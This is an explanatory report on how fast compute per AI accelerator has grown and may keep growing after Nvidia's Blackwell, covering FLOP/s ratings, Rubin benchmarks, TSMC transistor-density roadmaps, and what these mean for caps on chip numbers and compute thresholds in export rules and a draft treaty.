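# Physical limits that may slow the growth of compute per AI accelerator after Blackwell

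## What is compute per accelerator, and why does its growth matter to a cap on chips?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the massively parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million by late 2025. Compute per accelerator is the rate at which one accelerator can do arithmetic. It has risen with each generation, so a company that replaces its old accelerators with the same number of new ones gains computing power.

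A government that wanted to slow AI development could limit how many accelerators companies make or hold. Accelerators are expensive, physical and hard to make, and nearly all the leading ones come from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. But a cap on their number would not limit growth in compute per accelerator, which also increases training compute. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, better chips for about 27%, and longer training runs for the rest.

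After Blackwell, the chip generation Nvidia introduced in 2024, five limits would determine how quickly such a cap loosens: how densely manufacturers can pack logic transistors, how small they can make the memory on the processor (SRAM), how large an area a lithography scanner can print at once, how much heat a cooling system can remove, and how few bits AI models can use for each number and still work well.

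### From wafer to accelerator

A fabrication plant starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across. As IAPS describes the process, the plant coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away whatever the developed coating leaves bare. Hundreds of steps build up the transistors, the switches that make up digital logic, and then the metal wiring above them. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node, and its name, such as N3 or N2, no longer corresponds to any measured dimension.

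The wafer is then cut into rectangles called dies. After testing, the good dies go into a package, which protects them and connects them to the rest of the system. In an accelerator, TSMC's CoWoS packaging methods place processor dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a connecting layer, whose short, dense wiring moves data between them far faster than a circuit board could. The accelerator is the finished package, sold as one AI processor.

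*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) describes the Blackwell package, which holds two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography scanner can print, and eight HBM stacks. Together the dies carry 208 billion transistors on a little over 1,600 mm² of silicon, and a link of 10 terabytes per second between them lets them work as a single GPU.

"One chip" is therefore an ambiguous unit. Nvidia's documentation describes the GB200 superchip, which joins two Blackwell GPUs to a general-purpose processor, and the NVL72 rack, which holds 36 of those superchips. An inspector could count 36 superchips, 72 accelerators (the GPUs) or 144 GPU dies in that rack, depending on which of these the rules define as a chip.

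### What a FLOP/s figure measures

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. An operation is one addition or one multiplication of numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, which is done by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total. Each multiplication and the addition that follows it are together called a multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and a PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion.

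The same accelerator has many FLOP/s ratings. Dividing the figures on Nvidia's specification page for its eight-accelerator B200 system by eight gives these, in PFLOP/s for one B200:

| Number format | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 4.5 | 9 |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 9 | 18 |

The largest figure is eight times the smallest, though the hardware is identical. Number format accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for the other factor of two. When two of every four values are zero, Nvidia's circuits can skip the multiplications by zero, and the sparse rating counts the skipped work as if the accelerator had done it. A model that does not fit this pattern runs at the dense rate at best.

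Careless comparisons of chip ratings can understate or overstate improvement. The B300, an upgraded Blackwell, has the same sparse FP4 rating as the B200, 18 PFLOP/s, but its dense FP4 rating is 13.5 PFLOP/s, compared with 9 for the B200. Comparing only the sparse ratings would miss this improvement. Nvidia's throughput comparison between its next generation, Rubin, and the B200 could mislead in the other direction, because it uses sparse 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin and dense for the B200, according to its footnote.

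All of these are peak rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AI training achieves between 20% and 70% of the peak, because processors wait for data from memory and from each other. The peak is still a useful upper bound, and it is the figure manufacturers publish.

### Four factors

Compute per accelerator breaks down into four quantities:

**FLOP/s per accelerator = total die area × transistors per area × operations per transistor per clock cycle × clock speed**

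Clock speed is the number of ticks per second that pace the circuits. The equation is true by definition (the units cancel), so it can't be used on its own to predict anything. But it means that anyone making a claim about future growth has to specify which factor will grow.

The B200 works as an example. Lockwood, in technical notes on the product, lists 148 active streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic circuitry that repeat across the dies. Tirumala and Wong give 4,096 dense BF16 multiply-accumulates per block per cycle. Counting two operations for each, that makes 148 × 4,096 × 2, or about 1.21 million operations per cycle. Spread over 208 billion transistors, it comes to 5.8 operations per million transistors per cycle, and the rating of 2.25 PFLOP/s then implies a clock of about 1.86 GHz. In full:

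1,600 mm² × 130 million transistors per mm² × 5.8 operations per million transistors × 1.86 billion cycles per second ≈ 2.25 PFLOP/s (BF16, dense)

The same factors show where the B200's gain over the H100 came from. The H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, has 80 billion transistors on one 814 mm² die and is rated at 0.99 PFLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The B200's rating is about 2.3 times as high. Total die area roughly doubled and transistor density rose by about a third, while the product of the other two factors fell by about an eighth. Most of the 16-bit improvement therefore came from adding a second die.

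Each of the five limits acts on particular factors. Logic density is the second factor, transistors per area. SRAM also affects that factor, because memory cells are made of transistors and fill a good part of the die. If logic shrinks and memory does not, average density rises more slowly and memory takes up a growing share of the die. The scanner's maximum exposure, 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²), limits the area of a single die. An accelerator can exceed that area by combining dies, as Blackwell does with two, but this makes the package harder to build.

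Smaller number formats increase operations per transistor. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one that multiplies 16-bit numbers, so more of these circuits fit on a chip. In Blackwell, each block performs 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle in BF16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4, doubling each time the bit width halves. Epoch AI gives the same relation as a rule of thumb for the industry, and sees little or no room for formats to shrink further.

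Power can limit both an accelerator's clock speed and the number of operations each transistor does on average. Every time a transistor switches, it turns a little energy into heat, so a faster clock makes the accelerator hotter. Three versions of Blackwell listed by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, illustrate this: the air-cooled, 700-watt B100 reaches 1,750 TFLOP/s in BF16, the higher-power B200 reaches 2,250, and the liquid-cooled GPU in the GB200 rack reaches 2,500. If cooling cannot keep up, designers can slow the clock, or leave part of the silicon idle at any given moment, which lowers the average operations per transistor.

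These limits do not necessarily stop growth at a fixed point. A physical limit can be set by nature, such as the size of an atom. It can also be an engineering barrier, which lasts until someone finds another method, or a cost barrier, where the method exists but buyers may not want to pay for it. Most limits on accelerators are engineering or cost barriers. For example, the maximum exposure is a property of today's scanners, and manufacturers already get around it by paying for more elaborate packages. Number format is the closest to a hard limit, because a format needs at least one bit and the industry has already reached four.

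### How growth loosens a cap

Suppose a rule allows N new accelerators a year, each with a rating of P in the first year, and that ratings grow by a factor g every year. The compute added after t years is then

N × P × g^t

per year. The cap sets N, but N has no effect on the rate of growth. A stricter cap lowers the starting point, and compute added each year still grows by g. The time it takes to double is

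T = ln 2 / ln g

With g = 1.36, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.307, or about 2.25 years. This is close to the historical pace at a fixed number format. Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years. Under a cap of one million accelerators a year, the million made in the fifth year would have as much computing power as 3.4 million from the first. The five million made over the five years would have the computing power of about ten million first-year accelerators.

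If g is 1.6, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth factor in raw AI performance per chip since 2015, the doubling time drops to about a year and a half. If physical limits lowered g to 1.1, doubling would take more than seven years. Under a cap on accelerators held rather than made, total compute grows only as owners replace old units with new ones. Once they replace a steady share each year, their total compute also grows by a factor of g per year.

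The number of chips shipped and their total compute can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the compute in those shipments doubled because more powerful TPUs made up a larger share.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty that mostly avoids this problem by counting compute rather than chips. Any cluster with more than 16 "H100-equivalents" of computing capacity would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition that adopted the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods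 would probably be catastrophic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of the international agreement that many people have called for.

An H100-equivalent is 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a "total processing performance" of 15,840, which is the dense operation rate in trillions per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input (990 × 16). Weighting by bits gives a chip the same score in every format, as long as halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. A B200 scores 36,000 in BF16, FP8 or FP4, which makes it 2.27 H100-equivalents, so seven of them would fall just under the threshold and eight would exceed it. A B300 scores 36,000 in BF16 but 54,000 in FP4, and the definition does not specify which score applies.

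Scher and colleagues measure chips by operations per second because they judge that other properties, such as memory, matter less. That choice is easier to defend for training, which their draft mainly restricts, than for running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. No measure of hardware accounts for better algorithms, either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year, and their draft restricts AI research partly for that reason.

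The draft leaves room for a unit cap in one place, Article VI, which would let the coalition's executive council limit the total annual production of AI chips. It doesn't specify whether the limit would be in chips or H100-equivalents. The stated aim is to permit "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications." If g is 1.36 and owners replace each accelerator after four years, one-for-one replacement alone multiplies their compute by 3.4. Keeping compute constant would mean making about 26% fewer accelerators each year than the year before.

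## How fast has compute per accelerator grown, up to and including Nvidia's Rubin?

Estimates of g, the yearly growth factor in compute per accelerator, run from about 1.3 to more than 2. Most of the spread comes from differences in the accelerators compared and the number format used.

### Two published trends

The standard dataset is Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, which covers more than 180 accelerators. It includes any chip used to train a notable AI model, plus others clearly built for machine learning. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the 16-bit ratings and found that compute per accelerator grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The newest accelerators in that trend date from 2025, so it does not yet include Rubin.

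The second estimate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 AI supercomputers and examines 57 of them closely. Those 57 began operating between January 2019 and March 2025, and each ranked among the world's ten fastest by 16-bit performance when it started. Their performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.7. The number of chips per system also grew 1.6-fold a year, so the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year.

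Over five years, compute per accelerator would grow 4.7-fold at 1.36x per year and 10.5-fold at 1.6x per year.

Pilz and colleagues think the growth rates differ because leading supercomputers use leading chips, while the general trend includes average ones. The general list includes gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 and small inference cards such as the L4, but that mainly explains why chips in top systems are faster at any given time. For their speed to also grow faster, either the best chips must have improved faster than the rest, or buyers must have started adopting them sooner.

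The two datasets also count different circuits. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-center GPUs have had tensor cores, which only multiply small matrices, alongside general arithmetic circuits. Epoch AI's 16-bit series lists the H100 at 0.13 PFLOP/s, the speed of its general circuits, and a separate series lists its tensor-core speed, 0.99 PFLOP/s. For the B200, however, the 16-bit series uses the tensor-core speed, 2.2 PFLOP/s. This inconsistency raises the recent end of the trend, so 36% may somewhat overstate growth for a single type of circuit.

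The 1.6-fold annual rate is also sensitive to its sample, which covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The leading system in January 2019 was Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, which used Nvidia's V100, and in March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which used H100s and H200s. Performance per chip rose about eightfold between the two in a little over six years, or only 1.4-fold a year. Other systems in the sample must therefore have raised the fitted rate. Older chips in some of the early systems, for example, would make the trend steeper.

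Epoch AI's figure of 1.6-fold growth a year since 2015, current as of November 2026, is not tied to a single number format. That period includes the move from 32-bit arithmetic on general circuits to tensor cores and shorter formats. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that accelerators ran on average eight times as fast using tensor cores with 16-bit formats as they did in FP32, and 13 times as fast using tensor cores with 8-bit integers. Developers can switch from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores only once, and the eightfold gain equals three doublings, or about seven years of growth at the fixed-format pace.

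### Nvidia's flagships since 2016

Tracking one company's best data-center GPU avoids most of the sampling problems. The ratings and dates below come from Epoch AI's table for the first four accelerators and from Nvidia's specifications for the last two. "GB200" here means one of the two GPUs on a GB200 superchip, and its date is when it first went on sale.

| Accelerator | Date | 16-bit, dense (PFLOP/s) | Gain over predecessor | Growth factor per year |
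|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 0.019 | – | – |
| V100 | June 2017 | 0.12 | 6.3× | 4.6 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 0.31 | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 0.99 | 3.2× | 1.6 |
| GB200 | Late 2024 | 2.5 | 2.5× | 1.5 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 4 | 1.6× | 1.3 |

The V100's jump came with the first tensor cores. Rubin's gain is the smallest in the table, both in total and per year, and falls below even the 36% trend.

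That could mean that growth is slowing, or that Nvidia no longer designs mainly for 16-bit arithmetic. FP32 is a precedent for the second explanation. The H100 does 67 TFLOP/s in FP32 on its general circuits, and the B300 does only 80, because by then hardly anyone bought accelerators for FP32. The trend in a single format stops being informative once designers no longer prioritize that format, and this may be starting to happen with BF16.

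### GB200 and Rubin in every format

Nvidia presented Rubin on January 5, 2026, rating it at 50 PFLOP/s in NVFP4, its 4-bit format, and claiming five times Blackwell's inference performance (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026). That claim used a Blackwell baseline of 10 PFLOP/s.

The dense BF16 rating per accelerator is 2.5 PFLOP/s for GB200 and 4 for Rubin. Nvidia's specification sheets list BF16 figures for superchips with two GPUs each. The GB200 superchip's 10 PFLOP/s counts sparsity, which doubles the rating, while the Rubin superchip's 8 PFLOP/s is dense. SemiAnalysis gives the same dense BF16 rating for GB200, and dense ratings of 5 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 10 in FP4.

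Converting the gains into yearly rates also requires the time between the products. Epoch AI estimates that GB200 sales began in the fourth quarter of 2024. Nvidia has not published a date for Rubin's first shipment, but testers were still using a pre-production rack in July 2026, and Nvidia now describes Rubin systems as shipping. The interval is therefore about 1.75 to 2 years. The products' announcements, in March 2024 and January 2026, were 1.8 years apart.

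| Comparison | GB200 (PFLOP/s) | Rubin (PFLOP/s) | Gain | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, both dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× | 1.26–1.31 |
| FP8, both dense | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× | 1.87–2.05 |
| NVFP4, both dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5× | 1.87–2.05 |
| NVFP4, both sparse | 20 | 50 | 2.5× | 1.58–1.69 |
| NVFP4, GB200 dense and Rubin sparse | 10 | 50 | 5× | 2.24–2.51 |

The fivefold figure is partly justified because Rubin applies sparsity in a new way that doesn't require retraining the model, but it is still based on unlike ratings. For a model that doesn't use sparsity, the gain is 3.5× in the short formats and 1.6× in BF16.

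Part of the 4-bit improvement also arrived before Rubin. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack, which first sold in the second quarter of 2025, is rated at 15 PFLOP/s in dense FP4, and Rubin's gain over that is only 2.3×. In FP8 the GB300 is no faster than the GB200, so the full 3.5× gain came with Rubin.

### Where Rubin's gain came from

Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell's 208 billion. Its BF16 throughput is also 1.6 times Blackwell's, so throughput per transistor is about the same and the improvement comes from having more transistors.

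Blackwell has more transistors than the H100 mostly because Nvidia added a second die. Like Blackwell, Rubin has two dies close to the largest size a scanner can print, so its extra transistors came mainly from packing them more tightly. TSMC makes Rubin on N3P, a version of its N3 process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*.

A redesigned tensor core gave the short formats a further factor of two. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. Nvidia doubled the number of products in each sum that a tensor core handles per cycle, so a sum that takes four steps on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, specify that throughput doubled for FP8 and FP4.

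The ratings imply that BF16 did not get the same doubling. Rubin has 224 arithmetic blocks (streaming multiprocessors), compared with the B200's 148. Suppose that a GB200 GPU also has 148, and that a Rubin block does as much BF16 work per cycle as a Blackwell block. The ratings then correspond to clocks of 2.06 GHz for GB200 and 2.18 GHz for Rubin. If BF16 work per cycle had doubled too, Rubin's clock would have to be only 1.09 GHz, which is implausibly slow. In FP8, with the doubling, Rubin's clock comes out at 2.38 GHz. The gains then break down like this:

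BF16: 1.51 (blocks) × 1 (work per block per cycle) × 1.06 (clock) ≈ 1.6

FP8: 1.51 (blocks) × 2 (work per block per cycle) × 1.16 (clock) ≈ 3.5

Doubling only the short formats took relatively few transistors. As a result, Rubin doesn't follow the usual rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles a GB200's speed but makes a Rubin more than four times as fast.

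### The measure in US export rules

That change matters for any regulation that counts computing power. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), the same bit-weighted score as MIRI's draft treaty. A GB200, like a B200, gets the same score in every format:

- BF16: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000
- FP8: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000
- FP4: 10,000 × 4 = 40,000

A Rubin does not:

- BF16: 4,000 × 16 = 64,000
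- FP8: 17,500 × 8 = 140,000
- NVFP4: 35,000 × 4 = 140,000

In the draft's H100-equivalents, a GB200 counts as 2.5, while a Rubin counts as 4.0 by its BF16 score or 8.8 by its FP8 score. Up to six GB200s would stay under the draft's monitoring threshold of 16, compared with three Rubins by the BF16 score or one by the FP8 score. A rule that uses the highest score reflects what the hardware can do for developers who accept shorter number formats, but overstates its value to those who still need 16 bits.

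Over a longer period, TPP has grown faster than either published trend. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the TPP of the P100 from 2016, or growth of about 1.8-fold a year. The GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only 37-fold. Some of the growth per accelerator has come from putting more silicon and more expensive memory into each unit. A cap on the number of accelerators would give buyers an even stronger reason to pay for that.

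### What produced a thousandfold gain in ten years

In a talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that the inference performance of a single GPU had grown about a thousandfold in ten years, or doubled every year. He attributed the gain to four sources, whose factors multiply to 1,000. Epoch AI's figures show the same total gain, from 3.9 trillion FP32 operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to about 3,960 trillion 8-bit operations per second on the H100, counting sparsity.

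| Source of the gain | Factor | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | Hardly: the industry has since gone from 8 bits to 4 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | Only in small part |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | Yes, as long as density keeps rising |
| Sparsity | 2× | Not in the same form |

A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before it does any arithmetic. When an instruction performs only one multiplication and addition, this overhead can take many times more energy than the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction performs a whole small matrix multiplication, which spreads the overhead over hundreds of operations. Once arithmetic accounts for most of the energy, making instructions larger saves little more. Rubin's longer K makes them larger still, but Rubin also needs more multipliers to do twice the work per cycle.

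The gain from sparsity was largely theoretical. Nvidia's earlier version required developers to remove weights from a model and retrain it, and according to Ibarra and colleagues nobody used it. Without sparsity, the thousandfold gain falls to about five hundredfold, or 1.86-fold a year.

The manufacturing process is the source of growth that designers can most clearly draw on again, but it contributed only a factor of 2.5 in ten years, or about 10% a year. That rate is probably too low as a forecast for a whole accelerator, since designers can also add dies. Rubin gained a factor of 1.6 in under two years from having more transistors. But Dally attributes a factor of 200 to shorter number formats and complex instructions together, and neither can contribute as much again.

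### Measured gains in use

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published results for a pre-production Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight language model with 671 billion parameters. Ibarra and colleagues compared those results with SemiAnalysis's benchmarks of Blackwell, using tokens (the word fragments a model produces) per second per megawatt.

Rubin's advantage over the GB300 depends on how quickly each user gets a reply. Processing more users' requests together increases total output but slows each reply. Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 with current software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many near 200. The ratio reached 5.4 at 300 tokens per second, mainly because the GB300 could barely run that fast.

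Nvidia claims that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200. CoreWeave's data include a tenfold gain at about 150 tokens per second per user, but only against a GB200 running software from 2025. Against that same baseline, the gain was less than threefold at low speeds. The tenfold figure therefore combines better hardware with a year of software improvements, many of which GB200 owners have also received.

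Faster memory probably explains much of Rubin's advantage at high speeds. When few users share each pass through a model, an accelerator spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. A GB200 GPU reads 8 terabytes per second, while Rubin reads 22 according to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, or 19.2 according to Nvidia's current product page. Both documents list the same arithmetic ratings, though the datasheet describes all its values as preliminary.

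For a cap on units, the relevant figure is tokens per accelerator rather than per megawatt, which we can calculate from cost estimates by Ibarra and colleagues. They estimate that owning and running an accelerator costs a total of $3.57 an hour for Rubin and $1.84 for GB200. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, tokens from Rubin cost about 1.5 times less than tokens from GB200 with July 2026 software. Rubin must therefore produce about (3.57 / 1.84) × 1.5, or 2.9, times as many tokens per accelerator. This increase is between Rubin's gains in BF16 and in the short formats, and equals growth of 1.7 to 1.8 times a year. At 200 to 250 tokens per second per user, where Rubin's tokens cost three times less, the same calculation gives 5.8 times as many tokens per accelerator.

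These results may understate what Rubin will eventually do. Its software is new, and CoreWeave doesn't appear to have used the new sparsity feature. The test also used short conversations, while Rubin's larger and faster memory should help most with long ones.

Comparable measurements for training are not yet available. Nvidia projects that Rubin could train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 would need. That fourfold gain slightly exceeds the 3.5× difference in dense 4-bit ratings, so it presumably depends on doing most of the training in 4-bit arithmetic. A developer training in BF16 would get only the 1.6× gain that came with more transistors.

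## How much denser can logic transistors still be packed?

Rubin's 1.6-fold gain in BF16 came from fitting more transistors onto about the same area of silicon. Its successors will gain much less this way. TSMC's published plans imply that the transistor density of data-center chips will rise by only about 7–10% a year until around 2030.

### What sets logic density

Designers build digital logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function, such as combining two bits into one. The cells sit side by side in rows. Three dimensions determine how many transistors fit into a square millimeter:

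- **Gate pitch** is the distance from one transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off, to the next. It sets the width of a cell.
- **Metal pitch** is the distance from one wire to the next in the layers just above the transistors.
- **Cell height** is usually counted in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across the cell. A six-track cell is six metal pitches tall.

For a given mix of cells, transistor density is inversely proportional to gate pitch times cell height. TSMC's N3E process, which entered production in 2023, has a gate pitch of 48 nm. At this pitch, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023), cells 169 nm tall give about 182 million transistors per mm², and cells 143 nm tall give about 216 million. The shorter cells are 18% denser.

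The shorter cells also have weaker transistors. In N3E, current flows through fins, which are upright strips of silicon. The taller cells have three fins per transistor and the shorter ones have two. More fins let a transistor carry more current and switch faster, but they make the cell taller. TSMC lets designers mix cells of different heights on one chip, so they can use strong transistors where timing is critical and small ones elsewhere.

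Most of the last large increase in density came from shorter cells. WikiChip Fuse calculates that logic became 1.56 times as dense between N5, the process family used for Blackwell, and N3E. The gate pitch shrank by 6% and the spacing between fins by 7%, which together would make logic only 1.14 times as dense. The remaining factor of 1.36 must have come from making cells fewer fin spacings tall. Designers can't repeat this many times, because a transistor needs at least one fin and N3 already offers single-fin logic.

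### Why the pitches shrink slowly

The resistance of copper rises steeply once a wire is less than about 100 nm wide, and *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) puts the narrowest wires in leading chips well below 20 nm. Copper also needs a lining to keep it from spreading into the surrounding insulator, and the lining takes up a larger share of a narrower wire. The added resistance slows signals and turns more power into heat.

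Ruthenium, another metal, is less affected by this. At the December 2025 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), Samsung reported cutting the resistance of very fine ruthenium lines by 46% by aligning the metal's crystal grains. The Belgian research center imec built two layers of ruthenium wiring with a yield above 80% at a pitch of 16 nm, compared with 23 nm for N3E's tightest wires. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes both results and says imec expects ruthenium to start replacing copper between the A14 and A10 nodes.

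Shrinking the gate pitch causes a similar problem. Each pitch has to hold a gate, an insulating spacer on each side, and a metal contact that carries current to the transistor. As the contact gets smaller, its resistance rises sharply, and a slight misalignment can short it to the gate. For N3B, the first version of N3, TSMC had to add an insulating cap over each gate to prevent such shorts.

The gate also needs some length to block current when the transistor is off. Below about 10 nm, electrons increasingly tunnel through the barrier, and the transistor leaks. Many researchers thought 10 nm was the limit for silicon, but Intel showed a working transistor with a 6 nm gate in 2024. *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET* (Koch and Patel, 2025) judges that Intel could probably improve it enough for commercial use. Leakage is therefore an engineering problem, and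 leading-edge gates, which are still 10–20 nm long, have some room to shrink.

TSMC has already widened its gate pitch once to reduce costs. N3B had a gate pitch of 45 nm and, by WikiChip Fuse's estimate, needed 25 layers patterned with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, nearly 80% more than N5, with some layers exposed more than once. N3E returned to 48 nm and needed an estimated 19 EUV layers. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* explains that TSMC gave up some of N3's density to save money. Even so, SemiAnalysis found that N3's density gains at best slightly exceeded the increase in wafer cost, so each transistor became little or no cheaper.

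### TSMC's roadmap

The table shows TSMC's stated density gain for each step. The N3 and N3E figures come from AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility*, the N3P figure from AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, and most of the later figures from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Step | Density gain | What it measures | Volume production |
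|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3 | 1.7× | Logic | Second half of 2022 |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6× | Logic | 2023 |
| N3E to N3P | 1.04× | Chip | Second half of 2024 |
| N3E to N2 | More than 1.15× | Chip | 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | 1.07–1.10× | Chip | 2027 |
| N2P to N2U | 1.02–1.03× | Logic | 2028 |
| N2 to A14 | 1.2× | Chip | 2028 |
| N2 to A14 | 1.23× | Logic | 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | 1.06× (6% less area) | Logic | 2029 |
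| A16 to A12 | Not disclosed | – | 2029 |

N2P is a faster version of N2 for which TSMC has not advertised a separate density gain.

"Chip density" is TSMC's figure for an imaginary chip made up of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle tasks such as sending signals off the chip. SRAM and analog circuits shrink much less than logic, so the chip figure is usually well below the logic figure for the same step. N3E shows how large the difference can be. If logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and nothing else changes, the imaginary chip shrinks to

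0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81 of its former area

N3E's chip density gain is only about 1.23×, so the like-for-like drop to N2's 1.15× is much smaller than a direct comparison with N3E's 1.6× would suggest.

Even specialists can confuse logic density with the density of a mixed chip. WikiChip Fuse applies the 1.6× figure to the mixed chip, which can't be right if SRAM and analog circuits barely changed, because logic would have had to become four times as dense. For A14 the two measures are close, at 1.2× and 1.23×, because TSMC expects SRAM to shrink as well.

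### The rate for data-center chips

TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and personal computers, and one every two years for AI and other high-performance chips. Rubin uses N3P, and the next two data-center processes are A16 and A12.

A16 is later than first planned. *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) listed it for the second half of 2026, but TSMC's April 2026 roadmap moved it to 2027. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said the process would be ready in 2026 and the new date reflected customers' plans. At a forum in Munich in November 2026, TSMC said it expected volume production to start ramping up around the end of the year and the first A16 chips to appear about a year later (IT之家, *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*, 2026). Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman generation of GPUs.

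TSMC's figures allow an estimate of the total density gain from N3P to A12. N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3E, and N3P is 1.04 times as dense as N3E, so the gain from N3P to N2 is 1.15 / 1.04, or about 1.11×. The estimate assumes that N2P is as dense as N2 and that A12 improves on A16 by 1.2×, as A14 does on N2. Tom's Hardware expects a similar gain because A12 uses the same new generation of transistors as A14.

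N3P to A16: 1.11 × (1.07 to 1.10) ≈ 1.18 to 1.22

N3P to A12: (1.18 to 1.22) × 1.2 ≈ 1.42 to 1.46

The yearly rate depends on the dates used. N3P entered production in the second half of 2024 and A12 should follow in 2029, which gives 7–8% a year. Using product dates instead gives 9–10% a year, because Rubin arrived in 2026 and the first A12 accelerator would arrive in 2030 if it followed the process by a year, as with A16. If A12's undisclosed gain were 1.3×, the product-based rate would still be only 11–12%.

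In earlier decades, a new node typically shrank lengths by about 30%, which halved the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49) and so doubled its density. Density doubled roughly every two years, growing about 41% a year. At 7–10% a year, it takes seven to ten years to double.

Density gains will slow abruptly for accelerators. Moving from the N5 family to N3P helped raise the transistor count from Blackwell's 208 billion to Rubin's 336 billion. Moving the same area of silicon to A16 would raise it only to about 400 billion. That estimate uses an average for TSMC's standard mix of circuits, and an accelerator with a larger share of logic could do somewhat better.

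### Nanosheets and backside power

Fins have reached the end of their development, and N2 replaces them with nanosheets. In a nanosheet transistor, current flows through a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, compared with three sides of a fin. This gives the gate tighter control over the current, which reduces leakage and allows a shorter channel. N2 has been in production since 2025, and TSMC's later nodes through 2029 all use nanosheets, so the roadmap figures already include their benefit.

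TSMC's A16 process adds backside power delivery, which Intel already uses in 18A. In TSMC's earlier processes, signal and power wires both sit above the transistors, and wide power rails along the top and bottom edges of every cell add to its height. Moving the power wires to the other side of the wafer makes room for signal wires or allows shorter cells, and it reduces the power lost on the way to the transistors.

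TSMC connects its power wires directly to the underside of the transistors, which is the most demanding of the methods under development. Patel and Koch estimate that this could in theory shrink a six-track cell by about 25%, to 4.5 tracks. If logic shrank by that much and nothing else did, chip density would rise by 14%. TSMC puts the density gain for A16 at 7–10%, or 8–10% in the paper summarized in *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026).

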